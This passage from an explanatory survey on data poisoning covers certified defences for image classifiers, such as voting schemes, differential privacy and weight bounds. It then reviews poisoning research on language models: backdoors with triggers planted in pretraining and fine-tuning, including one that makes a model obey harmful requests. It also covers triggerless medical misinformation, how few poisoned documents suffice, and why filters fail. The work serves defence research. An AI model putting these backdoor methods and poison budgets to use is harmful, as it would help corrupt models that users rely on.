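Suppose that 34 of 50 networks vote "plane", 10 vote "bird" and 6 vote for other labels. With 12 changes, an attacker can move at most 12 votes from "plane" to "bird", which gives a tie at 22. CIFAR-10 numbers planes before birds, so "plane" wins the tie and r is (34 − 10)/2 = 12. If 34 networks had voted "bird" and 10 "plane", "plane" would still win the tie and the attack would succeed, so r would be (34 − 11)/2 = 11.5, rounded down to 11.

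A clean-label attacker alters images, and each alteration counts as two changes, removing the original and inserting the new version. The new version has different pixel values, so it may land in another part. If it does, one network loses the original and another gains the poison, which can change two votes. A certificate for 12 changes therefore covers six altered images, and a certificate for 11 covers only five.

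Levine and Feizi also have a variant for attackers who change only labels. Its networks first learn features from all the training images without using their labels, which is safe as long as the attacker hasn't changed the images. With 1,000 networks, at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images are still classified correctly if an attacker changes 392 training labels. That figure doesn't apply to clean-label poisons.

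### Certified accuracy

A certificate for a wrong label is of little use, so Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predicted labels are both correct and certified against r changes. At r = 0, this is clean accuracy.

Using more networks raises the largest possible certificate but lowers accuracy. With 50 networks, each learns from about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and is right 56% of the time, while the vote is right 70% of the time. At least half of the test images keep a correct label under any nine changes. With 250 networks, the largest possible certificate rises from 25 changes to 125, but each network learns from only 200 images. The accuracy of the vote drops to 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test images covers only five changes. With 1,000 networks, the vote gets fewer than half of the images right even without an attack.

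*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves the certificates by using each image to train several networks. The method splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to d networks. With 50 × d networks, each network still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each image still reaches a fiftieth of the networks. The certificates improve because the method checks the votes of the specific networks each image reaches.

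With d = 32, there are 1,600 networks. Suppose that one part goes to 32 of them, of which 20 vote "plane", 8 "bird" and 4 "ship". Switching a vote to "bird" narrows the gap between "plane" and "bird" by 2 if the vote was for "plane" and by 1 if it was for "ship". The 8 networks that already vote "bird" can't narrow it further, so a poison in this part can shrink the gap by at most 20 × 2 + 4 = 44. DPA's reasoning would give 64, because it treats all 32 votes as if they could switch from "plane" to "bird". To certify r changes, Wang and colleagues add up the r largest reductions over all the parts and check whether "plane" still wins.

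The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Finite Aggregation uses d = 32 in the version based on 50 parts and d = 16 in the version based on 250.

| Changes r | Altered images covered | DPA, 50 | Finite Aggregation, 50 | DPA, 250 | Finite Aggregation, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 44.3 | 46.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 34.0 | 37.6 |
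| 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25.8 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 | 15.8 |

The 500 altered images in the standard from-scratch trial count as 1,000 changes. To certify a prediction against them, a defender would need at least 2,000 networks that all agree, each trained on about 25 images. With 50 networks, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against only 12 altered images, or 0.024% of the training set. Gradient matching still succeeded on two-thirds of the easy dogs with 50 poisons, but those count as 100 changes, twice the highest number in the table.

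Small certificates are more relevant to transfer learning, where one or a few poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes certificates for classifiers adapted from a large pretrained model with only a few labelled examples.

Wang and colleagues call the measure in the table the certified fraction. They use "certified accuracy" for the lowest accuracy that an attacker could force on the whole test set with a single set of changes. If the attacker can flip either of two predictions but not both, the certified fraction is 0% and certified accuracy is 50%. The certified fraction is the right measure for targeted attacks, because the attacker needs to flip only one prediction. The difference was small where Wang and colleagues measured both. For one change and 50 DPA networks on CIFAR-10, the certified fraction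 was 67.9% and certified accuracy was 68.8%.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) also proposed a limit on how large certificates can get, in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to label an input correctly, then with N training examples no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons for that input, up to an unknown constant factor.

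The intuition is that n examples drawn at random from a set of N with N/n poisons will contain one poison on average. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn to classify a photograph, N/n is 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. A vote among 50 networks trained on 1,000 images each can certify up to 25 changes, which is half of N/n. Wang and colleagues conclude that if the conjecture is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already optimal up to a constant factor, provided they use the most data-efficient learner.

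Levine and Feizi's networks classified 77% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly after training on only 50 images each. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 1,000 images each classified 56% correctly. Half of the MNIST test images keep a correct label under 448 changes to the training set, compared with nine changes for CIFAR-10.

The conjecture applies to each input separately, so it also implies that inputs requiring more data to learn are easier to poison. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often on images that are hard for networks to classify.

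Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for simplified problems, and nobody has proved it for photographs. In one of these problems, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them all. In another, each class is a round cloud of points. In the proofs, the attacker imagines a second world, as plausible as the real one, in which the target has a different correct label. If the data in the two worlds differ by a share s, a learner needs on the order of 1/s examples to tell them apart. The attacker can make one world look like the other by changing a share s of the training set.

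*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that this reasoning may overestimate how effective attacks on overall accuracy are, because the same poisons may not work against many test inputs at once. The objection doesn't apply to attacks on a single target.

If the conjecture holds, larger certificates require networks that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a stronger set of random image transformations than the usual crops and flips. Their networks reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about half the data, so they could train twice as many networks. At a similar certified accuracy, the vote then tolerated roughly twice as many changes, and more than three times as many on a dataset of German traffic signs. They credit the augmentation, but on CIFAR-10 they also trained for 600 epochs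 instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower starting learning rate, which could explain part of the gain.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example by adding random noise to the training process or to the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in the data. Training is private with parameter α if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^α, so a smaller α means stronger privacy. (Papers usually write ε for this parameter, which is unrelated to the pixel bound.)

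Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this property to limit poisoning. Changing r examples is the same as changing one example r times, so the limit multiplies up to e^(rα). Suppose that clean training gives the target the poison class with probability p. Their theorem implies that after r changes, the probability is at most

$$p_r\leq\min\big\{e^{r\alpha}\,p,\ \ 1-e^{-r\alpha}(1-p)\big\}$$

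An altered image counts as one change here, not two. The table shows the bound for p = 1%.

| Changes r | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 7.4% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1 in most of their experiments. At that value, the guarantee is useful against 20 poisons but almost worthless against 50. To keep the bound at 20% with 500 poisons, α would have to be about 0.006, which requires much more noise and usually lowers accuracy.

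Private training of deep networks normally satisfies only a weaker definition, which also allows a small extra probability for each change. With α = 0.1 and an extra probability of 0.00001, the guarantee vanishes after 93 changes, so an attacker might succeed every time.

The bound describes the chance of success over all the noise the defender might draw. It therefore doesn't certify the prediction of one finished model, whereas DPA certifies predictions for one finished set of networks. The bound also requires the defender to keep the noise secret, although the attacker may know everything else.

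Ma and colleagues attacked private versions of the simple models logistic regression and ridge regression. In one test, they raised the predicted quality of a bad wine by altering 100 of 1,598 examples. Their attacks did more damage with more poisons, but less than the theorem allows. The attacks may have been too weak, or the bound may be too loose, since it doesn't account for how a particular model learns.

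### Gradient clipping without a proof

DP-SGD, the standard private method for deep networks, limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds noise. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this also helps against poisoning when the noise is too weak to give meaningful privacy. The tests used feature collision against trained models that the victim then retrained on poisoned data. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the target any wrong label at any epoch and overall accuracy fell by less than 5%, so the success rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's.

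Clipping worked fairly well against a single poison. For a logistic regression trained on shopping records, it reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. With a setting that added noise, the success rate was also 21%, and the network lost 15% of its accuracy.

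When the attacker could use several poisons, clipping alone barely reduced the success rate. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping level, although the average number of poisons it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding noise lowered the success rate to 7% and raised the average to 27.5 poisons, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

Hong and colleagues explain that clipping limits each poison's influence but not their combined influence, and that the noise averages out over many poisons. In the theory of Ma and colleagues, protection also weakens as poisons are added. Gradient matching relies on the combined influence of hundreds of poisons, so clipping seems poorly suited to stopping it, but Hong and colleagues didn't test that attack.

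### Bounds on the weights that training can reach

Voting and private training both change how the developer trains the model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how far poisons could shift the result of ordinary training. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, both starting at the weight's initial value. At each training step, it calculates the smallest and largest update that any allowed poisoning could cause, given that earlier poisons may already have moved the weights, and widens the limits to match.

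After the last step, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits. If all these models give a test input the same label, the prediction is certified. Such a proof can use the perturbation bound ε, which DPA does not use. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the developer has to clip gradients during training, because a single extreme example could otherwise move the weights without limit.

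The limits are valid but can be much too wide. For each weight, Sosnin and colleagues assume the poisons that would move that weight furthest, even though the worst poisons for one weight are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. Suppose one possible poison moves only the first weight and another moves only the second. An attacker with one poison can't move both weights, but the range includes a network in which both have moved. This excess carries over from step to step, so a large network with a long training run could easily end up with a range too wide to certify anything.

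Sosnin and colleagues tried the method on data from energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the method to machine unlearning and privacy, and covers attackers who replace whole training examples.

### Certificates from 2026

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to remove the excess caution. It presents what it calls the first general method for ordinary training that is both sound and complete, meaning that every certificate is correct and that the method fails to certify a prediction only when some allowed attack would work. Sosnin and colleagues had suggested mixed-integer programming for future work, but warned that solving even their gradient bounds exactly is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the model. Exact certificates for networks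 the size of a ResNet-18 therefore seem a long way off.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the protection from DP-SGD more precisely than an earlier analysis and reports higher certified accuracy. Its certificates shrink as training gets longer, and its main results use only eight epochs, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their DPA networks for 200.

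*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) directly addresses clean-label triggerless attacks. It builds on bagging, a voting scheme in which each network trains on a random sample of the data. Bagging certificates carry a small chance of error, which Wang and colleagues give as 0.1% for earlier versions. Adding noise to the training images lets the proof use the fact that a clean-label attacker may change each image only slightly. On MNIST, this gave much larger certificates than plain bagging when the limit on the changes was tight, but the advantage almost disappeared when the limit was doubled. Plain bagging was always more accurate without an attack.

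These results can't be ranked against each other because the papers assume different attackers. The two papers with CIFAR-10 experiments still use DPA and bagging, both from 2020, as baselines.

### Missing certificates and what certificates cost

Of these techniques, only the exact method shows whether a prediction without a certificate is open to attack. In the example with 34 votes for "plane" and 10 for "bird", the proof covers at most 12 changes because it assumes that the attacker can dictate the vote of every network whose data change. A real clean-label attacker would have to control those votes using slightly altered, correctly labelled images, so 13 changes might have no effect. An ordinary network has no voting certificate for any prediction, yet gradient matching failed in 92 of 100 benchmark trials against VGG11.

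Errors unrelated to poisoning also lower certified accuracy. Finite Aggregation with 50 parts has a certified accuracy of 50.3% at ten changes. It labels about another 20% of the test images correctly but can't certify them for ten changes, and it mislabels about 30% even without an attack.

How well the voting schemes would resist 500 real poisons is a separate question that requires an experiment, and none of the papers on voting discussed here reports one. If the poisons were spread evenly over 50 parts, each network would have ten among its 1,000 training images, which is still a poisoning rate of 1%. The vote might still resist the attack, because ten poisons may be too few to work and the attack would have to mislead many separately trained networks.

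DPA's proofs come with a large drop in accuracy. With 50 networks, DPA labels 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 95% for an undefended ResNet-18, although part of the gap may come from DPA's use of a simpler type of network. The empirical defences mostly kept accuracy between 88% and 93% against gradient matching and often let few attacks succeed, but they provide no proof.

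Training time depends on the method. At 1.5 minutes per network, Levine and Feizi could train all 50 in about 75 minutes on one graphics card. At the same speed, the 1,600 networks of Finite Aggregation would take about 40 hours, for a gain of at most 3.9 percentage points over DPA. The defender also has to run every network on every new input.

Voting schemes are likely to offer the least protection to the low-EPA inputs that need it most. Networks often classify such images differently even without poisoning, and a split vote gives a small certificate or none.

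## Evidence from language models

The defences and proofs so far protect classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers. Researchers who test poisoning in these models therefore have to decide what counts as a target and as a success.

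### What takes the place of the target image

The closest equivalent to the plane photograph is one exact prompt. But few attackers would care about a single wording, because people phrase the same question in many ways. Someone who wants a chatbot to spread a false claim about a vaccine would target the fact itself, so the attack has to work for any likely phrasing of the question. The target can also be a named entity, such as a politician the attacker wants the model to praise, or a whole task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to insert a year, an animal, a place or a person's name into poems they wrote from a title, but not into their answers to other tasks.

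These attacks are triggerless because the attacker adds nothing to the prompt, but the distinction from backdoors is less clear than it is for images. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer users named Michael in German. If a real Michael gives his name, nobody has tampered with the prompt, but anyone else could type the name as a trigger.

### How researchers score generated text

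The easiest method is to search the output for certain words, as Sun and colleagues did for 500 outputs per task. They acknowledge that the search misses variants, so a poem with "Guatemalan" in it doesn't count if the target word is "Guatemala". Matching can also overcount. In some of their settings, any animal on a list counted as a success, and an unpoisoned model may well mention an animal in a poem. They checked that unpoisoned models never mentioned the entities in unrelated tasks, but the relevant baseline is how often those models mention them in poems.

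Another method is to have a second language model judge each answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used GPT-4o to decide whether a model had complied with or refused a harmful request. A judge can recognise a meaning in any wording, but it also makes mistakes. When Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, questioned an unpoisoned model directly, their judge reported a problem in 30% of evaluations. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) instead uses human readers for all its labels of meaning.

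The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives two scores for the same model and outputs. The attack succeeded in about 4% of single attempts, but on 20% of prompts it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, with a 4% chance of success per attempt, about 73% would have shown at least one success. The successes were therefore concentrated on a minority of prompts, much as some images are far easier to attack than others.

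These rates are not comparable with those for images, because they measure how strongly an attack worked on one target, not how often it works across targets. A 50% success rate in the image benchmark means that half of 100 different targets received the poison class. In the tests of Draganov and colleagues, it means that one model named one entity in half of its answers to 50 similar questions. Those 50 answers also come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would perform in another run or with another entity.

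### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested how the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends on the size of the model and its training set. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

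Souly and colleagues poisoned training data to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

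| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same pattern appeared with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in further training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The pattern also held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

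All these experiments used triggers, and none tested whether poisons could change a model's answer to a single unmodified prompt. They therefore don't show that a triggerless attack needs a constant number of poisons. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

For backdoors, though, the finding undermines budgets stated as percentages. Percentages are still customary, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses them for the amount of poisoned data in its recording form. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would have about 155,000 documents of the average length in these tests, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. A filter tested at that rate might find the poisons because so many are similar, but miss a group of 250.

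Even a good filter would struggle with so few poisons. If clean documents are about as long as the poisons, the largest training set holds roughly 155 million clean documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would remove about 1.5 million to catch at most 250 poisons. Catching 60% of the poisons would leave 100, too few for the attack to work here, but an attacker who expected filtering could plant ten times as many. Voting certificates at least give their guarantee as a number of changed documents instead of a percentage, but covering 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 language models that all agree.

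Further training on clean data was the closest thing to a defence in these experiments. Souly and colleagues ran at least 1,700 steps of it after the German-switching attack had reached nearly 100% success. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes the attack most persistent.

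### Where the constant count breaks down

More demanding behaviours may need far more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a trigger meant to change how a model carried out tasks as an agent, using a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all the later training. It did so on only 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Even 2,500 is ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The result comes from one random seed, but the gap between 20% and about 1% is large.

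The effect of a given number of poisons can also depend on the amount of clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisons among 100,000 clean examples, but not from 400. With 500 poisons, the effect weakened as the researchers added more clean data. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers to Michael during each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data they tried, up to 400,000 examples. A developer would normally use the model from the end of training, when the rate may be lower.

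Clean data can even help the attacker. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the same model showed the behaviour at most 4% of the time. Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones is therefore not a dependable defence in fine-tuning.

Draganov and colleagues found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number for their attack, which makes a model favour a chosen entity. Mixing 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The attack needs no trigger, which may explain why it behaves differently from a backdoor, but the two also differ in other ways. In image benchmarks, neither the rate nor the count was enough to predict success. A language-model study should report both, along with the number of tokens, since Sun and colleagues' ten poisons made up 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens.

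### Medical misinformation and a check on the output

Planting false facts in training data could do harm without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles.

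*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. Neither the review nor Futurism makes clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 20% of answers had been harmful before, a relative increase would raise that to about 21%, and an increase in percentage points would raise it to 24.8%. The experiment covers only one topic, so it can't show whether some medical facts are easier to poison than others.

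Alber and colleagues checked the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases, instead of trying to find the poisons. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five warnings was false.

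Such a check works no matter how the false claim got into the model, and the defender doesn't need to retrain anything. But the 8% it missed may not be spread evenly over all claims. If the database has no entry for the fact an attacker has chosen, the check could miss the false claim every time. The check also can't help when the attacker wants to change a preference, such as a favourite country, because a preference is not true or false.

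### Defences tested on several targets and models

Some defences work very well against triggers, but they have nothing to disable when an attack targets an unmodified prompt. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tests one of these defences, MB-Defense, on several models and kinds of trigger. On Llama2-7B, with an ordinary phrase as the trigger, MB-Defense reduced the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 0% for toxic answers and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1.4 points of a cleanly trained model's.

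Sun and colleagues tested attacks without triggers on a range of targets and models. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, using four types of entity. On average, the attack succeeded in 38.8% of poems. The type of entity made a large difference in some settings. When models had to learn a category from poisoned examples with five mentions each, they included a year 77.9% of the time but a person's name 12.7% of the time.

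Sun and colleagues leave defences to future work, but two of their comparisons come close to testing them. Models normally learn only from the answers in fine-tuning data. When three models learned from the instructions as well, the attack's average success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The success rate was 4.7% when training changed all the weights, compared with 43.1% for LoRA, a method that trains only a small added set. Sun and colleagues think the poisons' influence is diluted when all the weights can change. However, they used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, which could explain much of the difference.

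Draganov and colleagues tested defences by fine-tuning four models to favour each of four entities under six conditions, making 96 runs. In one condition they removed 10% of the data at random, the kind of control that Han and colleagues lacked. The other five conditions tested two versions of a word-frequency filter, two versions of a filter based on a judging model, and paraphrasing every answer with another model. Each filter had an informed version, which used knowledge of the attack that a real defender wouldn't have. The table gives the published success rates for two of the models, in per cent.

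| Model and entity | Random removal | Word filter | Word filter, informed | Judge | Judge, informed | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64 | 74 | 80 | 74 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80 | 86 | 88 | 74 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33 | 10 | 20 | 31 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50 | 54 | 52 | 58 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66 | 72 | 68 | 74 | 46 | 32 |
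| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78 | 84 | 84 | 62 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59 | 59 | 57 | 47 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 32 | 52 |
| Average | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 | 51 | 36 |

Models trained on clean data almost never named the entities, so nearly all of these successes come from the poisons. The filters caught at most 6% of the poisons, and their average rates are close to that of random removal. Paraphrasing worked best, lowering the average from 58% to 36%. That drop is about three standard errors across the eight pairs of runs, so it is probably real, although the pairs share only four poisoned datasets. The datasets consisted entirely of poisons, so the results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who controls 1% of the data.

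The average hides large differences between entities. On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing reduced the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the UK rose from 36% to 52%. Results on that model varied even more with a classifier trained on real poisons from the same four attacks, which stopped the Stalin attack completely but left the Reagan attack at 56%.

Each cell of the table seems to rest on one training run, so some of this unevenness is noise. Draganov and colleagues also report a looser score, which helps estimate how much. It accepts three similar entities as well, such as Christianity for Catholicism, so it should never be lower than the strict score on the same answers. But it was lower in 10 of the 48 cells, by up to 16 points, which suggests that the two scores come from separately generated answers. The apparent rise for the UK is also 16 points, so it could be chance. Several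 training runs per entity would show whether paraphrasing fails to protect that target.
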